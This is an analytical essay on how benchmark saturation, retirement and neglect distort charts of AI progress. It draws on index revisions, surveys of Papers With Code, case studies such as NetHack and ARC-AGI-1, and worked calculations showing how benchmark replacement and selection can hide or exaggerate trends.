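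Version 4.1.1 followed on 6 August. Artificial Analysis mainly upgraded the AI models that grade answers, which raised scores slightly. Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 63. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 61 on the same version.

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 and removed GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, because models had saturated it. Nearly a year earlier, the top five models in the data of Akhtar and colleagues had scored between 82.9% and 87.7% on it, which already gives a value above 0.8 on their saturation index. Version 4.2 added two tests:

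- AA-Briefcase measures how well models carry out office work over many steps, and its questions are private.
- GDP.pdf asks models to reason about long documents, with 4,592 pages in total.

Artificial Analysis also gave more weight to tests with hidden questions. Within days it released another update to its index, version 4.3, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

The model's score fell by eight points because the index changed. For example, in an index that averages ten tests equally, replacing a test on which a model scores 95% with one on which it scores 30% would lower the model's average by 6.5 points.

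The updates also seem to have changed the order of the models. On version 4.1.1, Claude Opus 5 scored 63, two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 53. Claude Opus 5 could therefore have scored no more than 53, a drop of at least ten points, compared with eight for GPT-6 Astra. A chart joining the top scores published in August and September would show a fall from 63 to 53 in one month, even though developers had released stronger models in that time.

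Further changes soon followed in version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis scores, which Sebastian Raschka added to his online gallery of language models on 1 November 2026. That version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The Artificial Analysis methodology page describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests and keeps both AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Plotting a trend requires scores for every model on the same version, which means running old models on the new tests.

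### Are benchmark lifetimes getting shorter?

People who work with benchmarks often say that benchmarks stop being useful sooner than they used to. Whether this is true depends on what counts as the end of a benchmark's life.

| Benchmark | Start | Event taken as the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | Models passed the human score | under 18 months |
| GPQA | November 2023 | Artificial Analysis removed its hardest part | 34 months |
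| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI stopped reporting it | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | AI had solved every problem at least once | 14 months |

The SuperGLUE figure comes from *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). The table shows no clear decline in benchmark lifetimes, and the lifetimes aren't directly comparable. GPQA's would be 30 months instead of 34 if we counted it as ending in May 2026, when Epoch AI called the benchmark clearly saturated. SWE-bench Verified ended partly because of flaws, which could have been found earlier or later regardless of how fast models improved.

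A longer list could also be misleading if it included only retired benchmarks. Suppose that every year, half of the new benchmarks last one year and half last five. By the end of 2026, all the benchmarks from 2020 would have been retired, after an average of three years. Of those from 2024, only the short-lived half would have been retired, after one year. The list would show average lifetimes falling from three years to one, even though they hadn't changed. To avoid this error, researchers have to include benchmarks that are still in use and record how long they have lasted so far.

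The age figures from Akhtar and colleagues offer indirect evidence. If the benchmarks in their youngest group were one year old on average, and 43% of benchmarks saturated in their first year and 43% of the remainder in each later year, 94% would be saturated after five years. The study found only 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old. One explanation is that recent benchmarks saturate faster than older ones did. Another is that developers stopped reporting many old benchmarks after models saturated them, which left the more durable ones in the sample. A third is that the saturation index can fall again when one model pulls ahead. The data cannot separate these explanations.

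Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* but declined to estimate a replacement half-life, the time in which half of a group of benchmarks would need replacing. They say a sound estimate would require a definition of a useful benchmark fixed before looking at the data, dated records of scores, and estimates of uncertainty. Ho's remark that most benchmarks now saturate within months is therefore best taken as an informed impression, and it gives no comparable figure for earlier years.

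Even reliable evidence that benchmark lifetimes had shortened would not by itself show that AI was improving faster. Newer benchmarks could also saturate sooner because models score higher on them at launch or because scores rise more for the same gain in capability.

The cost of new benchmarks could also affect how long compilers keep old ones. Esposito and Zhang argue that replacements become more expensive as models improve. Their model assumes that useful questions have to keep pace with the best AI systems, and that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. The rising cost of replacement follows directly from the second assumption, which they support with data from micro1, a platform for expert work, where people able to write difficult questions are paid more.

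However, a benchmark can be harder for models without requiring rarer human expertise. Epoch AI says that one person can still make an interesting visual reasoning benchmark in about a week, as its furniture test suggests. Esposito and Zhang's argument applies better to text-only questions at the limits of expert knowledge. If new tests of that kind become too expensive to make, compilers may keep saturated ones for longer. Benchmark lifetimes measured up to removal would then grow, even if models were saturating each new test sooner.

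## What happened to benchmarks on which little progress was made?

Some benchmarks drop out of trend datasets while models still do badly on them. Scores stall, researchers stop publishing results, and a few years later the benchmark is missing from new charts without anyone having announced its retirement. If the benchmarks that disappear this way are mostly ones where progress was slow, the remaining ones make AI progress look faster than it was.

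These neglected benchmarks are hard to study because a missing score can mean either that models made no progress or that nobody tested them. Suppose the best published score on a benchmark was 30% in 2022 and no one has published a result since. Several teams may have tested newer models, scored about 30% again and decided the result wasn't worth publishing. Or perhaps no team tried, and a current model would score 90%. A chart without this benchmark leaves out a lack of progress in the first case and a large gain in the second.

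*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) had to interpret missing scores. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no results on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which the Indian models did best. The assessment treats many such gaps as deliberate, since several frontier models had already passed 90% on MMLU, but it adds that a developer may also omit a benchmark because of cost or strategy. Saturation is a likely explanation for MMLU because earlier scores were high. The last known scores on a neglected benchmark are low, so they don't indicate why later scores are missing.

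### A survey of 3,765 benchmarks up to 2022

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) is the broadest study of how benchmarks rise and fade. It analysed the computer vision and language benchmarks in a July 2022 export of Papers With Code.

The archive needed a lot of cleaning because anyone could enter results. The researchers arranged the tasks in a hierarchy by hand. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting database. The researchers also had to work out whether a higher value on each measure was better, as with accuracy, or worse, as with error rate. For 87 measures the archive seemed to use both directions, and they settled these by hand.

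The archive contained 3,765 benchmarks with at least one result. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates, and the share was almost the same for language (50%) and vision (52%). The rest, nearly half, had results from too few dates to show any trend.

Part of that gap exists because the archive missed results. To see how much it missed, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and read 365 of the papers that cited them. Fourteen reported a record score. At that rate, the full set of 7,595 papers would contain about 291 with records, but the archive had records from only 95, or about a third. Because this estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. If the archive missed ordinary results at a similar rate, it would include two results for a benchmark that had six published.

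Ott and colleagues nevertheless think that many benchmarks really did fail to find users. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined. The researchers then compared 20 popular datasets from that year with 20 unpopular ones:

| | Popular datasets | Unpopular datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of papers with results | 14 | 2 |
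| Had their own leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% |

This suggests that publicity and reputation affect which benchmarks people use, although authors who expect a lot of interest may also be more likely to set up a leaderboard. The comparison did not include difficulty, so it doesn't show whether hard benchmarks were more likely to fade, which we would need to know to judge the effect on trends.

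### Growth, plateaus and late bursts

Ott and colleagues looked at how the record score changed over time on the 654 benchmarks that had at least five entries over at least a year. Some benchmarks had several measures, so there were 1,079 curves. They used a neural network to sort the curves into three clusters by shape.

| Pattern | Example | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | ImageNet (sorting photographs into categories) | 460 | 43% |
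| Early growth, then a plateau | UCF101 (recognising human actions in video) | 378 | 35% |
| A plateau, then a burst | PROTEINS (classifying proteins by their structure) | 241 | 22% |

Progress on a benchmark can plateau because models have reached the highest possible score, because researchers have lost interest, or because the technology has stopped improving on that task. Ott and colleagues name all three causes, but the clustering cannot separate them, so the second row mixes benchmarks that models had mastered with ones that researchers had abandoned.

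The clusters also show when progress came but not how much there was. Before comparing the curves, the researchers rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1. A benchmark whose record crept from 10% to 11% and then 12% therefore has the same shape as one whose record went from 10% to 50% and then 90%. The same is true of their measure of relative improvement, which divides each gain by the total gain on that benchmark:

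relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

Both of these benchmarks would show two improvements of 0.5.

The requirement of at least five entries matters even more. Each entry on these curves is a new record, so five entries mean the record was broken at least four times. A benchmark whose first score nobody beat could not qualify, and 83% of the 3,765 benchmarks are missing from the clusters. The finding that 43% of curves showed continuous growth therefore applies only to benchmarks with at least five successive records.

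About a fifth of the curves rose sharply after a plateau, which shows that a stall need not be permanent. But people discover a late rise only if they keep testing, and some abandoned benchmarks might have shown one if testing had continued.

Ott and colleagues also classified every benchmark year by year. From 2019 on, a large number of language benchmarks, across many types of task, had no new record. However, this category doesn't separate benchmarks where new results fell short of the record from benchmarks with no new results at all. The researchers called a benchmark disbanded from the year in which its results stopped. They counted very few such cases before 2020 and the most in 2021. They warn that the 2021 count is probably too high, because a benchmark that gets a result every two years looks abandoned if the data end between results.

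All of this describes the period before 2022, when many results came from models trained for a single task. General-purpose models can now attempt almost any text benchmark without special training, so testing one on an old benchmark takes much less work. The share of benchmarks that go untested could be quite different today.

### What became of the archive

Nobody can update the study from the same source, because Papers With Code no longer exists in its original form. The site started in 2018 and joined Facebook AI in 2019 with a promise to stay neutral and open. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) report in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* that it disappeared in mid-2025. They say the lost data includes historical benchmark tables and can't be fully recovered, partly because outside contributors had entered many of the results.

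Much of the data survives. Codesota, a site that offers itself as a replacement for Papers with Code, points to a final public snapshot on the code-sharing site GitHub in its page *Papers with Code · API* (2026). The snapshot includes results and datasets. Researchers could use it to extend Ott and colleagues' analysis by up to three years, but it doesn't cover what happened to any benchmark after the shutdown.

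The replacements collect results more selectively. Papers With Code accepted results for any model, whereas Hugging Face's own platform requires the model to be publicly available on its site, according to López-Moreno and colleagues. A Hugging Face employee launched a new version of Papers With Code in May 2026. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reports that it held about 3,000 evaluations after a week. Posting as nielz_r on the discussion site Hacker News, Niels said he had so far processed only influential papers that he knew to be state of the art. This is a sensible way to start a leaderboard, but it is likely to leave out benchmarks on which nobody has set a record recently.

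### CommonsenseQA 2.0: low scores, then silence from the large developers

CommonsenseQA 2.0 contains 14,343 yes-or-no questions that people wrote in an online game, where they earned points for fooling an AI model. When Talmor and co-authors released it in January 2022, their best model scored 70.2%, GPT-3 scored 52.9% and people scored 94.1%. Since guessing would score 50%, the best model had closed a little under half of the gap between guessing and human performance.

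Large developers ignored CommonsenseQA 2.0. Ho and colleagues searched the blog posts, papers and videos of eight major AI developers in 2025 and found no scores on it. The benchmark stayed in Epoch's data only because other people had tested models on it.

Cost is unlikely to explain why developers did not publish scores on the benchmark, because yes-or-no questions are among the cheapest to run. Developers may have preferred better-known tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, on which they did publish scores. A current model might well score far above 70%, in which case the benchmark only looks unsolved. Mistakes in the questions could also keep scores down. Running a few current models on the benchmark would show whether it is still difficult.

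### NetHack: still hard when researchers came back to it

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates a new map each time someone plays. Researchers turned it into a test for AI in 2020. In a competition at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, hand-written programs did much better than trained neural networks, and no entry came close to winning the game.

Three years later, *BALROG* (2024) tested language models on six games, including NetHack. On NetHack, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progress, with a standard error of 0.40 points. Seven of the 13 results for models that received only text were exactly 0%. The best single run, by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached the third level of the dungeon. NetHack therefore has a later test of newer models, which shows that the game was still hard for them.

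BALROG's measure of progress makes the scores look especially low. It takes the depth and experience level a player reached and converts each into the probability that a human at that point would go on to win. Starting the game counts as 0% and winning it as 100%. A model could therefore improve noticeably at the early levels and gain only a point or two, because most people who reach those levels never win.

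NetHack also keeps a running score, which would show more improvement. But *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains agents on the game, notes that experts can win while deliberately keeping that score low, so it reports both measures. Whether a benchmark seems to have stalled can depend on which measure the person compiling the results chooses.

Researchers still test agents on NetHack. *AutoMem* (2026), a paper on training agents to manage their own memory, uses BALROG's version of the game and compares its agent with leaderboard entries for recent models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. But Ho and colleagues found no BALROG score from any of the eight developers, so a chart built from developers' announcements would omit the game.

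Cost may partly explain the lack of progress here. According to *AutoMem*, a full game takes between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. BALROG runs five games by default, so a model that chose every step separately and survived to the end would make at least 50,000 decisions per test. Weak models die early, so the test becomes more expensive as models get better at it.

Including a hard game in a larger collection keeps it in use but can hide its results. BALROG's other five games are easier, and one of them, TextWorld, is a text adventure that gives credit for each subtask, as Epoch AI explains. Suppose a model scores 60% on each of those five and 2% on NetHack. With all six weighted equally, its average is 50%. A newer model that scores 80% on each of the five and still 2% on NetHack averages 67%. Anyone who sees only the averages would see a 17-point improvement and miss the lack of progress on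 NetHack.

### ARC-AGI-1: slow progress for years, then near-solution

ARC-AGI-1, a test with coloured grids released in 2019, shows that it can be a mistake to dismiss a stalled benchmark. The prize-winning score in its competitions rose from about 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024. General-purpose language models improved even less, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to the ARC Prize Foundation.

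In December 2024 the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at a cost of $0.52 per task, and in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%. The foundation verified both results. The competition scores and the later ones come from different test conditions, but that can't explain a rise from 5% to 98% among language models.

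Better technology was probably the main cause, since language models had failed at the puzzles for years until models that reason at length succeeded. But attention to the benchmark also increased. The 2024 competition offered more than $1 million in prizes, and OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on part of the benchmark's public practice puzzles. It is hard to say how much that training contributed without a test of o3 that left it out.

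Dropping stalled benchmarks doesn't always make AI progress look faster, because it can remove later rapid gains along with the slow years. Someone compiling benchmark results who dropped ARC-AGI-1 in early 2024 for lack of progress would have missed one of the fastest rises in scores on any benchmark.

ARC-AGI-1 is not typical of neglected benchmarks, though. Its creators kept promoting it, ran competitions and tested new models themselves, so the burst of progress was bound to be recorded. CommonsenseQA 2.0 had no comparable campaign. People also remember ARC-AGI-1 partly because models eventually solved it, and nobody keeps a list of benchmarks that stalled and stayed unsolved.

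### Do models look better on the benchmarks that developers report?

If developers publish scores mainly on benchmarks where their models do well, the same models should look less capable on benchmarks that developers leave out. Ho and colleagues tested this with Epoch's data. They listed 41 benchmarks and marked each one as "optimized for" if any of the eight developers had published a score on it. The other 15 included BALROG, CommonsenseQA 2.0, SimpleBench, which is a set of everyday reasoning questions, and The Agent Company, which simulates office work.

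The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder. To make the comparison fairer, Ho and colleagues kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left 9 reported ones, and chose the 10 unreported ones with scores for the most models. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They placed one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups so that the two sets of estimates would share a scale.
2. They estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group.
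3. They repeated this with other benchmarks as the anchor and averaged the differences.

Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress at the average pace of 0.55 units a year.

To test whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers also divided the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each anchor. The p-value is the share of random divisions that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. It averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor, so random divisions produce a gap of this size quite often.

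This is decent evidence against a large effect. If developers' choice of benchmarks made models look a year more advanced than they were, the difference should have been around 0.55 units, more than four times what Ho and colleagues found.

The test could still have missed a moderate effect. If the differences from random divisions follow a normal distribution, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that a gap would have needed to be roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant. The test also compares how capable models look, not how fast they improve. An advantage of 0.12 units on reported benchmarks would leave the trend unchanged if it were constant, but would make the trend steeper if it grew every year.

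The larger limitation is that both groups come from Epoch's collection, which favours widely used benchmarks that are not yet saturated. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the kinds of benchmarks people create are systematically biased, and that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. If the reported and unreported benchmarks share such biases, they can agree with each other and still differ from benchmarks outside the collection.

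The unreported group also contains almost no benchmarks old enough to have become neglected. Ho and colleagues give release dates for 14 of the 15, and 13 of those appeared in October 2024 or later. These 13 were at most about a year old at the time of the study, so developers may not have adopted them yet. The other, CommonsenseQA 2.0, is older, and the 2024 cut-off excluded it from the comparison.

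A benchmark that fell out of use years ago and was not kept in any compilation has no recent scores, so no statistical method can include it in a test like this. Researchers would have to produce those scores themselves, for example by running current models on a random sample of old benchmarks from the Papers With Code snapshot.

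## Can turnover alone produce a steady trend?

Turnover can hide changes in the pace of progress, and in an extreme case it can make random movement look like progress. The size of the effect depends on which benchmarks leave a dataset, when they leave, and what the compiler plots.

A simulation would be the cleanest way to measure turnover's effect on the trend. A researcher would simulate models that improve at a chosen rate, test them on benchmarks that are regularly replaced, and compare the measured trend with the chosen one. Repeating the test without replacing benchmarks would show how much of the error came from turnover. A search of preprints found no simulation with this design, although several works address related questions.

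### What published models and simulations cover

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses benchmarks that change in response to models, by alternating between data collection and model training. The paper proves that models improve at first but can stop improving after only three rounds. A more complex design, in which the rounds depend on one another in a hierarchy, guarantees more progress. The paper also simulates dynamic benchmarks on two popular datasets. Because it studies whether the cycle produces better models, its results don't show how replacing benchmarks affects a chart of scores.

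Esposito and Zhang model what happens to a benchmark that nobody replaces. In their formula, a model's score is the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + systematic bias + noise/B

B, the benchmark's validity, is the sum of how well each question separates the current frontier models. If half of a set of equally useful questions become too easy, B falls by half and the noise doubles. This gives compilers a good reason to replace old tests, but the model doesn't include replacements, so it can't show how they affect a trend.

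*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) uses simulated scores to study the combined effect of missing results, gaps in difficulty between tests, and missing results that favour some models. The scores come from a formula compatible with the statistical method being evaluated, which makes the method's task easier than it might be with real data. The experiment isolates the effect of incomplete testing rather than the effect of replacing tests over time.

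Ho and colleagues ran the closest published experiment, on synthetic data, which is described at the end of this section. It combines rising difficulty with missing scores, random noise and a particular way of detecting acceleration, so the four calculations below first show the effect of turnover alone. They use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple and do not come from a published study.

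### Under steady progress, the average score stays at 58%

Suppose a compiler adds each benchmark when the frontier score on it is 20% and replaces it with a new one on the day the score reaches 90%. Every benchmark has slope 1, so one unit of capability raises the logit of the score by 1. The frontier scores on the benchmarks in the set are evenly spaced in logits between 20% and 90%.

1. A score of 20% has a logit of ln(0.2/0.8) = −ln 4, or −1.39.
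2. A score of 90% has a logit of ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or 2.20.
3. The climb is therefore ln 9 + ln 4 = ln 36, or 3.58 logits.
4. The average score is the area under the S-curve between those two points, divided by the length of the climb. The area up to any point x is ln(1 + e^x), so the area between them is ln(1 + 9) − ln(1 + 1/4) = ln 8, or 2.08.
5. Dividing 2.08 by 3.58 gives an average score of 58%.

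The rate of progress does not appear in any of these steps. It affects only how long each benchmark stays in the set.

| | Capability rises 1 logit a year | Capability rises 4 logits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the set | 58% | 58% |
| Time each benchmark stays | 3.6 years | 0.9 years |
| Replacements a year in a set of 12 | 3.3 | 13.4 |

The average would stay at 58% even if progress suddenly became four times as fast, because all the benchmark scores would rise faster together and remain evenly spread. In a set of 12 benchmarks, the average would move up and down by about six points as scores rose and new benchmarks replaced old ones. If progress stopped, no benchmark would reach 90% and be replaced, so the average would stop moving at about the same level. A flat average score is therefore compatible with any pace of progress, including none.

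In practice, compilers are slower to remove benchmarks, as Artificial Analysis was with GPQA Diamond. If each benchmark stayed for another six months after reaching 90%, the average would be 62% at the slower pace and 71% at the faster one, because scores would rise further in those six months at the faster pace. If progress sped up, the average would therefore rise once and then stay flat again.

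The average also depends on the score at which benchmarks enter. If every benchmark entered at 10%, the top of the launch range that El Filali and Bedar recommend, the same calculation would give an average of 50%. At 0.1%, the bottom of that range, the average would be 25%. If benchmark authors moved from the top of the range to the bottom, the average score could therefore halve over a few years while models kept improving at the same pace.

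Someone compiling an index who wants it to rise might add one point each time a new benchmark replaces an old one. With 12 benchmarks, the index would gain 3.3 points a year at the slower pace and 13.4 at the faster one. It would track progress correctly as long as the rules and the slopes stayed the same.

If the compiler removes benchmarks at 80% instead of 90%, the climb shrinks from 3.58 logits to 2.77, and the index rises 29% faster with no change in the models. If removal stays at 90% but authors launch benchmarks at 5%, the climb grows to 5.14 logits and the index rises 30% more slowly. A compiler who replaced four tests every January would get a straight line of four points a year, however the models performed. Such an index measures the replacement schedule, which people can change for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

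There is also little reason to give every replacement the same value, since one may follow a large advance and another a small one. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that three tests built in response to saturation, MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam, pursue different goals, and argue that they do not fit on one timeless scale of difficulty.

Counting new models instead of new benchmarks causes the same problem. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, describes a case in which only one company is still releasing models and has a far better one in reserve. If the company releases that model in a single step, a chart of each model's rank rises by one place. If it releases 100 small upgrades leading up to the same model, the chart rises by 100 places over the same period.

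### Deleting failures can turn random drift into progress

Models were improving in the first calculation. To show the effect of selection without any average progress, suppose instead that scores start at 20% and drift at random, with moves up and down equally likely and equally large in logits. The compiler keeps a benchmark in the record if its score reaches 90%, but deletes it and all its past scores if the score falls to 5% first.

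This is the gambler's-ruin problem from probability theory. A gambler makes fair bets until the money runs out or reaches a target. The chance of reaching the target is the distance from the starting point to the lower limit, divided by the distance between the two limits.

1. A score of 5% has a logit of ln(0.05/0.95) = −ln 19, or −2.94.
2. The distance from the starting point down to the lower limit is −1.39 − (−2.94), or 1.56 logits before rounding.
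3. The distance between the limits is 2.20 + 2.94, or 5.14 logits.
4. The chance of reaching 90% first is 1.56/5.14, or 30%.

Thirty percent of the benchmarks gain 3.58 logits and 70% lose 1.56, so the average change is zero. Once the compiler of the record deletes the benchmarks whose scores fell, every remaining benchmark rises from 20% to 90%.

The record would also show a definite pace. If the random movements over one year have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the benchmarks that reach 90% take (5.14² − 1.56²)/3, or 8.0 years, on average. That would look like 3.58 logits of progress in eight years, or about 0.45 logits a year. Larger random movements would make the false progress look faster. With a standard deviation of 2 logits, the average climb would take two years, and the apparent pace would be 1.8 logits a year.

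This only works if the compiler deletes past results. If the compiler stopped updating a benchmark at 5% but left its old scores in the chart, the chart would still show the decline from 20% to 5%. But past results are easy to delete. A chart of the last decade that includes only the benchmarks people still remember leaves out the histories of all the others.

The calculation isolates the effect of selection and does not describe real data, because frontier scores cannot fall. A failed benchmark appears as a flat line on a chart of frontier scores, and deleting flat lines makes the average rise steeper. But if every line were flat, deleting some would leave no rising lines. Selection among frontier scores can therefore exaggerate progress, but it cannot produce an upward trend when there has been no progress, except when lucky runs set records.

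### Saturation and neglect bias the pace in opposite directions

Benchmarks also differ in how quickly models improve on them. Suppose that the frontier score rises by 0.1 logits a year on half of all new benchmarks, by 0.5 on a quarter, and by 1.5 on the remaining quarter. The average pace across new benchmarks is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.55 logits a year

Four benchmarks enter the dataset each year: two slow, one medium and one fast. Each enters when its frontier score is 20% and leaves only when that score reaches 90%. This is a rise of 3.58 logits, so each benchmark stays for 3.58 logits divided by its pace. After enough years, the number of benchmarks of each kind settles at the number entering each year multiplied by the time they stay.

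| Pace (logits a year) | Share of new benchmarks | Time in the dataset | Number in the dataset | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 35.8 years | 71.7 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 7.2 years | 7.2 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 2.4 years | 2.4 | 3% |

The average pace of the benchmarks in the dataset is 0.88 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 1.5, or about 0.18 logits a year. This is about a third of the 0.55 average across new benchmarks, because fast benchmarks saturate and leave the dataset while slow ones accumulate.

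If people lose interest in the slow half of new benchmarks as soon as they appear, those benchmarks never enter the dataset. The dataset then has 7.2 medium benchmarks for every 2.4 fast ones, so three quarters are medium and one quarter are fast. The average pace is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.75 logits a year, which is 36% above the average across new benchmarks.

Most neglected benchmarks probably fall between these extremes, with people reporting scores for some time before giving up. If the slow benchmarks leave after five years, for example, the dataset contains ten of them, and the average is (10 × 0.1 + 7.2 × 0.5 + 2.4 × 1.5)/19.6, or 0.42. The table repeats the calculation for other delays.

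| When slow benchmarks leave | Average pace in the dataset |
|---|---|
| At once | 0.75 |
| After 1 year | 0.64 |
| After about 2.1 years | 0.55 |
| After 5 years | 0.42 |
| After 10 years | 0.31 |
| Only at saturation | 0.18 |

With a delay of about 2.1 years, the two biases cancel and the dataset gives the right average. That would be a coincidence, and it would end if people became quicker or slower to abandon a test. If the delay fell from five years to one, the measured pace would eventually rise by about 50%, from 0.42 to 0.64 logits a year, even though the pace on every individual benchmark stayed the same.

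A dataset can also show a false slowdown in AI progress simply because it is getting older. Suppose it starts empty and benchmarks leave only at saturation. For the first two years nothing leaves, so the average pace is 0.55. By year five the fast benchmarks have begun to leave. The average has fallen to 0.41, and by year ten it is 0.31.

The distortion arises because benchmarks count for more the longer they stay in the dataset. Counting the pace on every benchmark once, including the abandoned ones, would give 0.55. That requires measuring the slow benchmarks long enough to know their pace, and many real benchmarks have too few results for that, as Ott and colleagues found in Papers With Code.

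*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried to recover missing results statistically in a related setting, where researchers choose which standard datasets to report their models' scores on. It used a Heckman model, which estimates at the same time what determines a score and what determines whether anyone reports it. The model then estimates the correlation between what it can't explain about the scores and what it can't explain about the reporting. A positive correlation means that people tend to report scores that are better than expected, and a negative one means that they tend to report scores that are worse.

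For each task in Papers With Code, *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* selected the eight datasets with the most reported results. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1, a standard sign that the data cannot determine it. The other estimates differed in sign and included 0.87 for two related image recognition tests and −0.90 for machine translation.

The method needs something that affects whether researchers report a result but does not affect the result itself. Conference page limits and dataset release dates are two candidates. Without such information, researchers cannot determine the size or direction of the bias from existing scores. Anyone trying to correct a trend for neglected benchmarks using only published scores would face the same problem.

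### Steeper benchmarks can hide a slowdown

In the fourth calculation, AI progress slows to half its former pace just as authors start making benchmarks that are twice as steep. The frontier score's logit rises each year by the benchmark's slope multiplied by the gain in capability.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in capability a year | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Slope of the benchmarks | 1 | 2 |
| Gain in logits a year | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |
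| Time from 20% to 90% | 3.58/0.6 = 6.0 years | 3.58/0.6 = 6.0 years |

Scores rise and benchmarks last exactly as before. A method that assumes all benchmarks have the same slope therefore gives a constant estimate of 0.6 units of progress a year and misses the slowdown. If progress stays at 0.6 while the slopes double, the method's estimate doubles to 1.2.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes this problem. Progress could be slowing while new benchmarks cover narrower and narrower ranges of ability, so that the two changes cancel and the trend looks roughly linear. Progress could also be speeding up while new benchmarks cover wider ranges, with the same result.

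Testing the same models on old and new benchmarks can reveal a change in slope. Suppose two models differ in capability by 0.5 units, and the weaker one scores 50% on both an old benchmark with slope 1 and a new one with slope 2. The stronger model then scores σ(0.5), or 62%, on the old benchmark and σ(1), or 73%, on the new one. In logits, the gap between the models is twice as large on the new benchmark because its slope is twice as steep.

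Statistical methods that estimate a separate slope for each benchmark use comparisons like this one. According to the essay, these methods can separate changes in models from changes in benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, though it may be shifted or stretched. On a real benchmark, a group of unusually hard tasks could flatten part of the curve and cause the method to underestimate how fast capability is rising.

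Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a straight line to models' results on the new version of a test against their results on the old one. A slope of 1 means that the new version spaces the models in the same way as the old version, though it may be harder or easier by a constant amount. A slope above 1 means that the new version spreads them further apart. Small changes in slope are hard to detect when few models have been tested on both versions.

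Costa compared the time horizons of seven models on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time-horizon suite. When the logarithm of the version 1.1 horizon is plotted against that of the version 1.0 horizon, the slope is 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A chart that used version 1.0 for early models and version 1.1 for later ones would therefore combine two scales on which the same improvement amounts to a different number of doublings.

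Costa compared six models that had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and the result depended on the scale used. In logits, the slope was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.16, so there was no clear sign that the spacing of the scores had changed. In percentages, the slope was 1.31. Costa does not treat MMLU-Pro as a new version of the same test because it has different questions, more answer options and a greater emphasis on reasoning.

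With so few models, both comparisons had about an 80% chance of detecting a 25% change in spacing. They could easily detect the doubling in the calculation above. But a rise in slope from 1 to 1.25 could hide a slowdown from 0.6 to 0.48 units a year, and a comparison of this size would miss that rise about one time in five. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change would take between 23 and 31 models in common, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Fewer might be enough if the models covered the whole range of scores on the old test.

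### Epoch's experiment with synthetic data

Ho and colleagues built artificial data to find out whether their method for putting models and benchmarks on one scale could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. The example settings in their paper work as follows:

1. They create 600 models, with release dates spread at random over the study period. Capability rises in a straight line, plus random noise, until a chosen date when it starts to rise faster.
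2. They create 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty starts above the capability of the first models and rises as fast as capability did before the acceleration.
3. They select a random quarter of the benchmarks for each model and calculate its scores.
4. They keep only scores between 5% and 95%.

The method estimates every model's capability from the remaining scores alone. It then fits two straight lines to these estimates, concentrating on frontier models and choosing the date where the lines meet. The method reports an acceleration if the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

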